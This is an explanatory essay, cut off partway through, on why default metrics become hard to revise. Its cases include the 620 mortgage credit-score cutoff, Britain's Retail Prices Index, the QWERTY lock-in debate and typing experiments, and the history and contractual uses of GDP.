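# How Default Metrics Become Hard to Revise: Keyboards, GDP, Credit Scores, Engagement and AI

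## What it means for a metric to become hard to revise

A metric is a rule that turns observations into a number that people use to compare things or make decisions. Credit scores, gross domestic product and the test scores of AI models are all metrics. Organisations often pick a metric early because the data are at hand, then write it into contracts and laws, program it into software and train their staff to use it. If a better metric appears years later, the old one may stay in place because so much depends on it.

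One example is the 620 credit score threshold in American mortgage lending. In the mid-1990s lenders began to use FICO scores, which summarize a person's credit history in one number, with higher scores meaning lower risk. In 1995 Freddie Mac, which with Fannie Mae is one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, told lenders in a letter that a basic review was enough for applicants scoring above 660, but that they should review files below 620 with particular care. The threshold was meant to prompt closer review by a person, and Bubb and Kaufman show in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* that both companies told lenders they would still buy loans below it. But lenders had a contractual duty to follow the guidance, and the companies also coded the threshold into the underwriting software that most lenders used. An applicant with a score of 620 became noticeably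 more likely to get automatic approval than a near-identical applicant with 619.

In 2000 Fannie Mae changed its program, Desktop Underwriter, so that it worked out its own risk rating from the underlying credit report. Even so, the line at 620, which had been a cue for closer reading, later became a strict cutoff when Fannie Mae raised its minimum score from 580 to 620 in December 2009. The company had evidence for the change. A spokesman told HousingWire that recent loans below 620 had become seriously delinquent at about nine times the rate of its other loans. The cutoff remained until 16 November 2025, when the software stopped applying any minimum score to new loan files under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). Fannie Mae had thus kept the 620 line after the first reason for it no longer applied, and then enforced it for a second reason for almost sixteen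 years, alongside a program that assessed the same risk more fully.

### The basic terms

A credit score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case the chance that a borrower will repay. People often choose a proxy because it is convenient. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of the h-index, which rates a scientist by the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Its inventor recommended it as easy to compute from an existing citation database, and Manheim thinks the available data largely determined the choice.

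A default metric is the one people use unless someone makes the effort to choose another. The credit score cut-off of 620 became a default partly through software. Lenders ran Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, or Freddie Mac's equivalent, even on loans they meant to keep and loans too large for either company to buy, so the cut-off spread to those loans too.

A metric is entrenched when it has become much harder to change than it was at adoption, because other things now depend on it. A metric that was just as hard to change at adoption is not entrenched in this sense. Part of the added difficulty is switching cost, which is what a user must spend or lose to move from one standard or metric to another. Switching costs include new software, retraining, renegotiated contracts and a break in a long series of records.

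An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and benefits. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a reason to focus on credit scores near 620, since their research found that the small group of borrowers at or below that score accounted for about half of eventual defaults. But Bubb and Kaufman doubt that any single cut-off was ever optimal, because the best one would vary with the rest of an applicant's file. If the 1995 letter had said 630, the 2009 minimum might well have been 630 too, although this can't be tested.

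A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same standard. It can also be a penalty for not using that standard. When Freddie Mac adopted its credit score thresholds, Fannie Mae still used different rules and received loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. Fannie Mae quickly adopted the same thresholds. Economists have formally modeled how such effects can lock a whole market into one standard, and the typewriter keyboard is the best-known test case.

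### Update, redefinition and displacement

People who call a metric "unrevisable" may mean that it can't be updated, that it can't be redefined, or that it can't be displaced. An update puts new data or parameters into an unchanged definition. A redefinition changes how the metric is calculated but keeps its name and uses. A displacement gives the metric's role in decisions to a different metric.

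The 620 rule changed in two of these ways. Fannie Mae redefined it for joint applicants by averaging the borrowers' median credit scores instead of using the lowest one, as the company explained in *Another Step to Unlock Homeownership for Underserved Borrowers*. The 2025 change was a displacement, in which a minimum standard based on the underwriting software's own credit assessment replaced the rule, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025).

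A metric can be updated on schedule and still become a worse measure. The sociologist Robert Hauser made this point about the official American poverty line at a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Measurement in the Social Sciences* (2011). The line changes only with consumer prices. Living standards and the share of family budgets spent on food have changed, so each correct update has carried forward a definition that fits less well.

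Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) shows how much the three kinds of revision can differ in difficulty. It is the country's oldest measure of consumer prices, and its faults come from its method. HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) concedes that the RPI has at times greatly overestimated inflation and at other times underestimated it. Updating the index is routine because a 2007 law requires the Authority, which oversees official statistics, to publish it every month.

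Redefining the RPI has proved much harder. In 2019 the UK Statistics Authority asked for the index to be discontinued eventually and, until then, calculated with the methods of the CPIH, a newer index that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs. The change was statistically routine. Statisticians join a new method to an old series with a chain link, which takes the last value from the old method and applies the growth measured by the new method from then on. If the old index stands at 300 and prices rise by 0.2% the following month, as measured by the new method, the next value is 300.6.

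The RPI was hard to change because index-linked gilts, a type of government bond, have interest and repayment tied to it. According to a letter from the Chancellor, the finance minister, a fundamental change to the RPI needed the Chancellor's consent if the Bank of England judged it materially detrimental to the holders of certain of these bonds. The Bank judged that the proposed change was, and the Chancellor withheld consent until the last of those bonds matures in 2030. The Authority then set the change for February of that year.

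The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, calculated in *The long-run difference between RPI and CPI inflation* (2024) that taking half a percentage point off RPI inflation in 2029-30 would lower government borrowing by £3.9 billion that year. It added that this overstates the real effect, because bond markets have known of the plan for years. Private individuals also had money at stake. The consultation received 831 responses, 257 of them from members of the British Airways pension scheme. Among the 106 responses that called the chain-link method statistically rigorous, 47 also said that this was irrelevant.

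The RPI has been displaced as a headline measure of inflation but not in the terms of the bonds. The Office for National Statistics has made newer indices its headline figures. The main points of the inflation bulletin it published in November 2026 give the CPIH, at 3.7%, and the closely related CPI, at 3.6%, but omit the RPI (ONS, 2026). The bonds still pay by the RPI because their terms name it. Those terms don't fix the index's formula, however, so in 2030 the payments will follow the new method without anyone amending a contract. The government relied on the same point when it refused to compensate bondholders. A contract can thus block displacement but make redefinition very powerful once the legal obstacle has gone.

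### Gaming is a separate problem

Writers on metrics usually worry about a different failure, Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people or systems optimise for it. Keith Hoskin's well-known paraphrase is "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower point that a statistical relationship policymakers observe may break down once policy starts to rely on it. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. According to Manheim, Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, whereas Goodhart saw an inference failing because the rules had changed, which can happen without cheating.

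Neither law addresses how hard a metric is to replace. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions asked. Students would probably respond with pointless questions, but the teacher can scrap the rule the following week without anyone outside the classroom having to do anything. American units of length are hard to replace even though nobody can game them. An inch is as exact as a centimetre, but the social scientist George Bohrnstedt told the National Research Council workshop that political and commercial interests had worked against the country's adoption of the metric system. (An inch is a unit rather than a metric in the sense used here, but the obstacles are of the same kind.) The RPI is a similar case. Its trouble came from its formula, and the people who resisted the repair had no need to manipulate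 the figure.

The two problems can still make each other worse. *The Measure Is the Arena* (Voinea, 2026) describes a sequence in which a public score invites comparison, comparison attracts rewards, people adapt their behaviour to the rewards, and institutions build routines around the result. Those who have adapted most successfully then have the most to lose from a new metric. But blatant gaming could just as easily speed up revision, because it gives critics their best argument for replacing the metric. Voinea illustrates this conceptual account with machine-learning benchmarks, citation counts and ratings of corporate responsibility, but does not test the sequence.

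### Metrics as infrastructure

The idea that a metric can become infrastructure comes from research on technology in the workplace. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, followed a software system designed for about 1,400 biologists who study the nematode worm *C. elegans*. They visited 25 laboratories and interviewed or observed more than 100 biologists. Most of those they spoke to liked the system, but most had not signed on to it. Many turned to the World Wide Web and similar tools. The system failed for several reasons, including uneven computing skills and the sudden arrival of the web, but its failure shows that people can like a new tool and still not switch to it.

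Star and Ruhleder treat infrastructure as a relation between a thing and the people whose work rests on it. A cook making dinner can ignore the water pipes, but a plumber works on them directly. Star and Ruhleder list eight features of infrastructure, and several apply easily to metrics. Infrastructure is embedded in other systems, as the 620 line was in software and contracts. People learn it as part of joining a group, and afterwards it seems natural to them; generations of typists learned the QWERTY layout this way. It also grows on an "installed base", which has its own inertia. Optical fibres run along old railway lines, so the shape of a modern network depends partly on where the railways were built.

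People also tend not to notice infrastructure until it fails. A loan officer whose applicant scored 700 had no reason to think about the 620 cutoff, but an applicant who scored 619 did. Criticism of a working metric is therefore hard to organise, because the people with the most influence over it may seldom see the cases it handles badly.

Voinea applies the account to metrics and argues that a metric becomes infrastructure when databases, dashboards, reporting templates, funding procedures and professional norms all incorporate it, and people stop seeing it as a choice. Many metrics never become infrastructure. Voinea expects a measure to avoid lock-in if it is only weakly tied to rewards, if the people who maintain it revise it often, if users contest it openly, or if they deliberately rank it below qualitative judgement.

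### Who would have to change, and who can make them

To judge how entrenched a metric is, it helps to ask who would have to act differently if the metric changed and who has the authority to make them.

Revising the 620 minimum meant that lenders would have to change, and Fannie Mae had authority over them because lenders who sell to it sign a contract that binds them to its guide. The company announced the change in a two-page document on 24 September 2025, and the minimum was gone less than eight weeks later. A metric with many users can therefore still be revised. Fannie Mae's authority was limited, however. Lenders must still request a score for every borrower, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, and they may keep their own minimums, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Other programmes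 also set their own rules. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, requires a score of at least 580 for its standard loan with a 3.5% down payment (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026).

The change to the RPI affects bondholders, some pension scheme members and anyone else with a contract that uses the index. Three parties shared authority over it. The Statistics Authority could propose a new method, the Bank of England assessed the harm to bondholders, and the Chancellor could refuse. Ending publication of the index would require an act of Parliament, and the government said in 2019 that it had no plans to seek one.

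### What a fixed metric is good for

Entrenchment can be useful. Hauser told the National Research Council workshop that standard measures let researchers make valid comparisons across times, places and groups, and give policymakers and the public a common understanding. He ranked the unemployment rate as the most successful of the public metrics he discussed, even though it leaves out people who have given up looking for work and therefore understates distress when unemployment is high. Including them would make the current rate more accurate but harder to compare with rates from earlier decades. Hauser also warned that too much standardisation discards information and can make a large body of evidence misleading.

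A fixed metric also makes commitments possible. An investor who lends for decades against a price index needs some assurance that the borrower will not rewrite the index to pay less. In Britain the borrower was the government, and the consent rule was an odd safeguard, because the minister who had to consent was the one whose borrowing costs would fall. Two successive Chancellors still withheld consent. Holders of the protected bonds kept the index they had bought, but correcting the index had to wait nearly eleven years, from March 2019 to February 2030. In the meantime, Britain continues to publish an inflation figure that its own statisticians consider defective.

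## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over lock-in

QWERTY is a keyboard layout, not a metric, but it matters here because economists developed the theory of lock-in largely by arguing about it. Lock-in occurs when users stay with a standard because so many others already use it, even if they would now choose differently. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the keyboard to show how an early choice could outlast the reasons for it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. The dispute mixes the question of whether QWERTY became standard because of the order of early events with the question of whether anyone is worse off because of it, and the evidence on the two differs a good deal.

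### Why the letters lie where they do

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in October 1867. On his machine each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper carriage, where the typist couldn't see the print. The typebars often jammed. David (1985) explains in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that once a bar stuck, every further stroke printed the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look.

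Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard but had abandoned it by late 1872. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) quotes a letter from that November in which his partner, James Densmore, complains about the new layout: "I had to unlearn as well as learn." The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics made the last adjustments.

Sholes's correspondence is evidence against the popular story that he wanted to slow typists down, since in 1877 he was worrying about machines that lost a twelfth of a second on each letter. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that Sholes placed letters side by side in the ring of typebars only if they rarely occur together. This is a simpler method than the one in another story, that he separated the most common letter pairs in English. Kay tested this by counting the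 letter pairs in *A Tale of Two Cities* that would have fired neighbouring typebars on an 1896 Remington. QWERTY produced 158, about one every 860 words, while an alphabetical layout would have produced 9,649, or one every 14 words.

The count shows that the layout suited the machine, but there is less evidence of what Sholes intended. Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 of Densmore's papers and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They attribute the scarcity to trade secrecy, but men who thought the layout unimportant would also have written little about it.

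David also repeats the story that Remington put the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, estimates the odds that those letters would all fall in the top row by chance at about 1 in 5,000. This is evidence only against random placement, which nobody had proposed. Galbraith and Kay now consider the salesman story unlikely.

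### David's argument

QWERTY's early lead was small, with not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. These came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for the layout was disappearing. Over the next decade, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

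David's explanation begins with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers had adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. He names three conditions that then locked the layout in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter and a typist's memory of the keys are useful only if they match, so an office had to consider which typists it could hire, and a learner had to consider which machines offices owned.
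- **Economies of scale.** Each QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable, and each trained typist made the machines more valuable, so the cost of using the whole system fell as it spread. This is the network effect at work.
- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** Typists could not cheaply convert their skill to another layout. Manufacturers could by then change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

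The same conditions can hold for a metric. An index-linked bond has to match its index, for example, and a long statistical series is an investment that nobody can easily convert. But unlike the 620 minimum or the RPI, the keyboard had nobody in charge who could instruct every typist, typing school and office to change together.

David concluded that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system." As evidence, he pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. It puts the vowels under the left hand and the most common consonants under the right, so that 70% of strokes fall on the home row, compared with 32% on QWERTY, according to TIME. David reported that in US Navy experiments, retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard repaid its cost within ten days of their return to full-time work.

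### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur had already given the idea a mathematical form in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half the buyers are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and the other half are S-types, who prefer B. Each buyer chooses once, when the old machine wears out, and takes whichever technology is worth more at that moment. An outside observer knows everything except the order in which the buyers will arrive.

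Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. To an R-type, A is worth *a*, plus *r* for each earlier adopter of A, and B is worth *b*, plus *r* for each earlier adopter of B, where *a* is larger than *b*. An R-type therefore chooses A unless B is ahead by more than (*a* − *b*)/*r* adoptions. S-types prefer B and choose it unless A is far enough ahead.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses numbers adapted from a later version of the model. An R-type values A at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has adopted either technology, while an S-type values A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, so the critical lead is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20 adoptions.

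While neither technology is more than 20 purchases ahead, each buyer follows their own taste, so each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Eventually enough buyers of one type arrive to push the lead past 20. From then on both types buy the leader, and the other technology never sells again. With these numbers, A and B have equal chances of winning, and the contest lasts about 440 purchases on average. A small subsidy to the loser would come too late, because the gap in value widens with every sale. If adoption had no effect on value, the market would settle near an even split whatever the order in which buyers arrived.

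Neither technology is better for everyone in that version, so the outcome depends on history but is not inefficient. Arthur needed different payoffs to get an inefficient result. Suppose that all buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 4, and that every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1 for A and 3 for B. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and picks A, and every later buyer does the same.

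Liebowitz and Margolis objected that a supplier of B who foresaw this could sell below cost to the first buyers and recover the loss later. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology. That assumption fits the keyboard poorly, since Dvorak patented his layout and promoted it hard for decades.

### Why nobody switches alone

Buyers in Arthur's model choose once and gain only from earlier adopters, whereas typists can relearn, and their gains depend on what other typists do next. Suppose 101 typists all use QWERTY. For each typist, QWERTY is worth 10, plus 0.1 for every other person who uses it. A better layout is worth 12, plus 0.1 for every other person who uses it, minus the effort of relearning.

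| Outcome for one typist | Relearning costs 1 | Relearning costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays with QWERTY | 20 | 20 |
| This typist switches alone | 11 | 9 |
| Everyone switches | 21 | 19 |

If relearning lowers a typist's payoff by 1, every typist would gain 1 from a general switch, but anyone who switches first would lose 9. Staying with QWERTY is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no typist can do better by switching alone. The equilibrium is inefficient, as *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) points out, because everyone would be better off if they all switched together. A campaign would need to persuade only 46 of the 101 typists, since each of the rest would then gain by following.

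If the burden of relearning is 3, a general switch would leave everyone worse off by 1, so staying with QWERTY is the right decision. In both cases, an observer would see everyone typing on QWERTY. Persistence alone therefore can't show that a standard leaves its users worse off than switching would. To find out, someone has to measure how much better the alternative is and how long it takes to learn.

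### What the typing experiments found

In *Typing Errors*, published in Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis describe their search for the Navy report behind the ten-day figure. They could not get it from the Library of Congress, the National Archives or the Navy's own library, but eventually found a copy at Dvorak International, which was run from the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

In the 1944 experiment, 14 Navy typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, improved by 28% with further training on QWERTY.

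The comparison has serious faults. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives IQ and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak typists. It also calculated the two groups' gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. The stated reason was that three QWERTY typists had scored zero at the start. Including later, faster tests raised the QWERTY group's starting figure, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut its measured gain by almost half.

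Dvorak himself ran the experiment, according to Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who later tested the keyboard. Dvorak was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and he stood to profit from his patent. Together with the scoring, his financial interest leaves the ten-day figure without support, though it doesn't prove the result false. The figure is also hard to believe because Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that it implies a return of about 2,200% a year, which employers with large typing pools would hardly have ignored. David's argument that firms seldom pay for skills workers can take elsewhere is fair for slow investments, but a firm that recovers its money in ten days has little reason to worry about resignations.

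The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, commissioned Strong's study, published in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training on Dvorak while ten typists of matched skill trained on QWERTY. The Dvorak group improved more slowly, and Strong advised the government against a change. His design was much better than the Navy's because both groups received further training, but the sample of 20 was small. All 20 were experienced typists, so the results don't show which layout a beginner should learn.

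Other retraining studies found similar delays. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists reached at most 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group the same extra practice on QWERTY.

Ergonomic studies put Dvorak slightly ahead of QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis cite three estimates of its advantage in average typing speed, which Kay lists as 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Puffert reports that the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman put QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%. Galbraith and Kay find QWERTY better than Dvorak at alternating between the hands, which tends to speed up typing, but they checked only the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triplets in English.

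Suppose a trained typist spends 100 hours learning a new layout, about the least that Strong's typists needed, and then types 5% faster. The typist must type for roughly 2,000 hours to make up the lost output. That is about a year for a full-time typist and more than five years for someone who types an hour a day. If the gain is only 2.3%, it takes over 4,300 hours.

### Three degrees of path dependence

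Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the concept behind the story in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which separates three claims that they think other economists treat as one. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a person keeps parting their hair on the side they happened to start with. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when they made it, or changing it now would cost more than it is worth. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is inferior and someone could feasibly have avoided it, or could still correct it.

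They argue that only the third degree is a market failure, and that David's claim about the Navy experiment implies QWERTY is a third-degree case. In the example of the 101 typists, a relearning cost of 3 would rule out the third degree today. A cost of 1 would leave it possible, but only if organising the switch cost less than the 101 units the typists would gain in total.

Puffert, who defends the concept, accepts much of this. He agrees that the cost of changing keyboards now appears to outweigh the benefit. He denies that David's case rested on market failure, which the 1985 article mentions in less than a sentence. He considers the third-degree test useful for deciding whether a government should intervene, but much less useful for explaining how an outcome came about. A second-degree case can still be expensive. British railways kept their undersized coal wagons until after the Second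 World War, and one historian puts the potential saving in operating costs at about 56%. Changing the wagons would have meant compensating many separate owners.

Liebowitz and Margolis's most successful historical argument is against the popular legend that QWERTY won out because of a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, touch-typing on a Remington, beat Louis Traub, who used a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different keyboard. Newspapers of the time show that such contests were common and that Remington did not always win. Seven months after McGurrin's win, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute on a Caligraph in Brooklyn. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that rival keyboards had a fair chance and lost on merit. They add that most offices buying typewriters had no typists yet, so a maker with a better layout could have trained typists to use it.

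Puffert answers that they never showed that makers offered such training in the years that mattered, whereas David did show that independent schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY before other keyboards. Until someone finds out how much training the makers gave, David's account of QWERTY's rise is plausible but unproven.

Kay has argued both sides. In 2011 he wrote that a layout with even a 2.3% advantage should normally win in a competitive market unless something blocks it, and that David's three conditions were the likely obstacle. By 2025 he and Galbraith had concluded that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence at all, because Sholes designed it well and on purpose. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because QWERTY could have been an excellent solution to jamming typebars in 1873 and still have survived later because people had learned it. Kay's own work on foreign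 keyboards supports this. He argues that the German layout swaps Y and Z, and the French one moves several letters, to keep common pairs in those languages apart in the typebar ring. German and French keyboards still have those changes, although they no longer have typebars.

### Keyboards that anyone can rearrange

Computers have since provided a rough test of David's three conditions. In the 1980s the Apple IIc came with a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, and David doubted that people would use it much. QWERTY still dominates, even though almost any computer can now make the same change in software and enthusiasts have continued to design new layouts, such as Colemak in 2006.

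For people with their own computer, remapping removes most of the technical interrelatedness, because they can set the machine to whatever layout they have learned, but learning a new layout still takes hours. QWERTY's survival therefore suggests that trained skill can keep a standard in place after the equipment no longer does. Liebowitz and Margolis read the same fact as support for their side, because switching now requires only retraining and hardly anyone thinks the gain is worth it. The two readings are compatible. If another layout offered an advantage of a few per cent but took 100 hours to learn, most trained typists would stay with QWERTY, and that would be the right choice for them.

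Users of a metric can rarely abandon it on their own in this way. Holders of index-linked gilts, for example, can't each choose their own index.

Beginners are a better test than trained typists because they have no QWERTY skill to lose. If relearning were the only obstacle, each new generation would drift towards any layout that was clearly better, but none has. This may be partly because computers arrive set to QWERTY and learners sometimes have to use other people's machines. The gain may also be too small for most people to notice. Galbraith and Kay cite a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest of eight groups were slow, careful typists, for whom typing a few per cent faster would make little difference.

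## Gross domestic product in treaties, budgets and contracts

Nobody could order typists and typewriter makers to change keyboards together, but the definition of gross domestic product (GDP) has recognised custodians. National statistical offices follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international manual that the United Nations first published in 1953 and has since replaced four times. The definition has therefore changed often, but the use of GDP has changed much less, and treaties, budgets and bonds now depend on it.

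GDP is the value of everything produced within a country over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Statisticians count only final products, to avoid double counting. If a miller buys wheat for £1 and sells the flour to a household for £3, the two sales add £3 to GDP, because the price of the flour includes the cost of the wheat. Nominal GDP values output at current prices, while real GDP uses the prices of a fixed base year, so that changes reflect quantities and not inflation. All these figures are estimates, as the High Court judge Picken (2023) stressed in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, a case about which of two versions of real GDP a contract required.

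### What the first estimates left out

In 1932, during the Depression, the US Senate asked for figures on national income. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work and reported in January 1934 that national income had roughly halved since 1929. He also told Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes this warning and adds that GDP is still the number governments watch most closely.

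Kuznets left out the unpaid work of housewives, mainly because nobody had a reliable way to price it. The economist Arthur Pigou had already pointed out that, under such a rule, national income falls if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, even though she does the same work.

GDP also omits the depletion of natural resources. An oil producer adds the value of each barrel to GDP and subtracts nothing for having one barrel fewer in the ground. GDP doesn't subtract wear on machines and buildings either, which is why it is called "gross". Net domestic product does, but depreciation is hard to estimate, and GDP became the headline figure.

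The most disputed choice was how to treat government spending. Kuznets regarded much of it, including spending on armies and police, as a cost of keeping society running rather than something people consume, and he wanted a measure of peacetime welfare to exclude it. War planners, however, needed to know how much of total production they could turn over to weapons. In 1941 James Meade and Richard Stone drew up wartime accounts for the British Treasury. A year later the US Department of Commerce published estimates of gross national product (GNP), a close relative of GDP, that counted all government purchases of goods and services as final output. Kuznets was still objecting in 1948, when the Commerce Department's statisticians published a reply to him.

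By then the wartime approach was spreading. Stone chaired the committee whose 1947 report led to the first SNA, and the organisation that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe pressed its members to produce comparable accounts. The timing suggests path dependence, since governments settled the definition just after a war in which they had needed to count weapons as output. But Kuznets's alternative would have required statisticians to decide which public services benefit people directly, and they might well have rejected it in peacetime too.

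Other definitions of national output were workable. The Soviet bloc used the Material Product System, which left out most services, including health care and education, as unproductive. It disappeared in the early 1990s along with most of the planned economies that had used it.

### Four new versions of the manual

Later versions of the SNA redefined GDP. The 1993 version treated firms' spending on software as investment, and the 2008 version did the same for research and for weapons systems. This raises GDP because statisticians subtract a firm's running costs from its output but do not subtract its investment. The United States began counting research as investment in 2013, as part of a wider overhaul of its accounts that raised GDP for 2012 by 3.6%.

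The UN Statistical Commission adopted the latest version of the System of National Accounts in March 2025. It counts data as an asset and the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. The second change responds to an old complaint, but it lowers only net domestic product, so GDP still doesn't account for depletion. In a policy brief on alternatives to GDP, Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari note that the new manual covers some aspects of sustainability but keeps broader measures of progress out of the core accounts. The target date for full implementation is 2030. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP expects many countries to find this difficult.

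### How a rebasing nearly doubled Nigeria's GDP

Countries also revise GDP by rebasing, which means moving to a more recent base year. The SNA recommends doing this every five years, or every ten at most, because relative prices change. Suppose a mobile phone cost as much as 20 sacks of grain in the old base year and two sacks in the new one. Measured in grain, each extra phone then adds ten times as much to real GDP at the old prices as at the new ones. An old base year therefore tends to exaggerate growth when the products of the fastest-growing industries have become cheaper.

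Statistical offices usually introduce new surveys and methods at the same time, so a rebasing is often partly an update and partly a redefinition. In April 2014 Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics moved its base year from 1990 to 2010. Its estimate of 2013 GDP rose 89%, from 42.4 trillion naira to 80.2 trillion, and Nigeria overtook South Africa as the continent's largest economy. The increase came from activity that the old surveys had missed or barely covered, not from the new base-year prices, since both figures are in 2013 prices. Telecommunications, a tiny industry in 1990, went from less than 1% of measured GDP to almost 9%.

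Every ratio that uses GDP changed as well. For instance, a public debt of 8 trillion naira would be 18.9% of the old GDP figure but only 10.0% of the new one. Tax revenue as a share of GDP would fall by the same proportion, so the government would look like a safer borrower to a lender but would seem to a tax inspector to collect too little.

More frequent revision makes these jumps smaller. Australia gave up fixed base years in 1998 and now chains each year's growth to the previous year's, so its price weights never get far out of date. Nigeria, by contrast, had been using a base year that was 24 years old.

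### Rules written as a share of GDP

A protocol to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set reference values for European Union (EU) members' government deficits (3% of GDP) and debt (60%). NATO members agreed in 2014 to aim for defence spending of 2% of GDP. In June 2025 they raised the target to 5% by 2035, including 3.5% for core defence. Most of the EU's budget comes from contributions proportional to each member's gross national income (GNI), which is GDP plus net income from abroad. GDP also affects which countries can get cheap development loans, how agencies rate their credit and how lenders judge their debts. *Towards A New Compass of Progress* (Tsuyuki-Tomlinson, 2026) argues that changing the statistics will achieve little unless these rules change too.

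A government can get closer to a target set as a percentage of GDP by revising its GDP figure. In 2006 Greece announced a revision that would have raised its GDP by about 25%. This would have reduced a deficit of 3.5% of GDP to 2.8%, below the EU's 3% limit, with no change in taxes or spending. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, examined the revision and in 2007 accepted an increase of 9.6%, which would have left the same deficit at 3.2%.

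A higher GDP makes a country's debt look smaller, but it also raises the amount the country must spend to meet the NATO target and may increase its payment to the EU budget.

### Britain's extra bill from the EU

In October 2014 the European Commission told Britain that it owed an extra €2.1 billion, about £1.7 billion, by 1 December. Statistical offices across the EU had revised their GNI figures as far back as 2002, partly to deal with gaps in coverage that Eurostat had identified. Each country's contribution depended on its share of the EU's total GNI, so if every member had raised its figure by 5%, nobody would have owed more. Britain's figure had gone up by more than most. France was due a refund of about €1 billion and Germany one of almost €0.8 billion.

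The prime minister, David Cameron, refused to pay by the deadline. In November the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced that Britain would pay £850 million in two instalments the following year, and said that he had halved the bill. The reduction came from Britain's rebate, a long-standing discount on its contributions. The House of Commons Treasury Committee later found that the evidence did not support Osborne's claim. Britain did gain time, because EU governments changed the rules to let members delay unusually large adjustments, but they did not change the formula.

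The EU had protected its budget from a larger redefinition. In September 2014 its members began to publish GDP under a new European accounting standard, based on the 2008 SNA. But the law on contributions still specified the 1995 standard, so the EU kept using the old definition for its budget until a new law took effect in 2016. For two years, each member's GNI figure for the budget was different from the one economists used.

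### Argentina's GDP-linked securities

Argentina's dispute began with a debt default in December 2001. In 2005 and 2010 the government offered creditors new bonds on terms that were easier for it to meet. It expected the economy to grow by about 3% a year in the long run, but some creditors expected faster growth. The government therefore added securities that would pay extra if those creditors were right. The securities paid about $10 billion in total, according to Picken.

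Payment was due for a given year only if real GDP was above that year's benchmark level and had grown faster than the benchmark. The contract listed the benchmarks in a table, in 1993 prices. A cap limited total payments.

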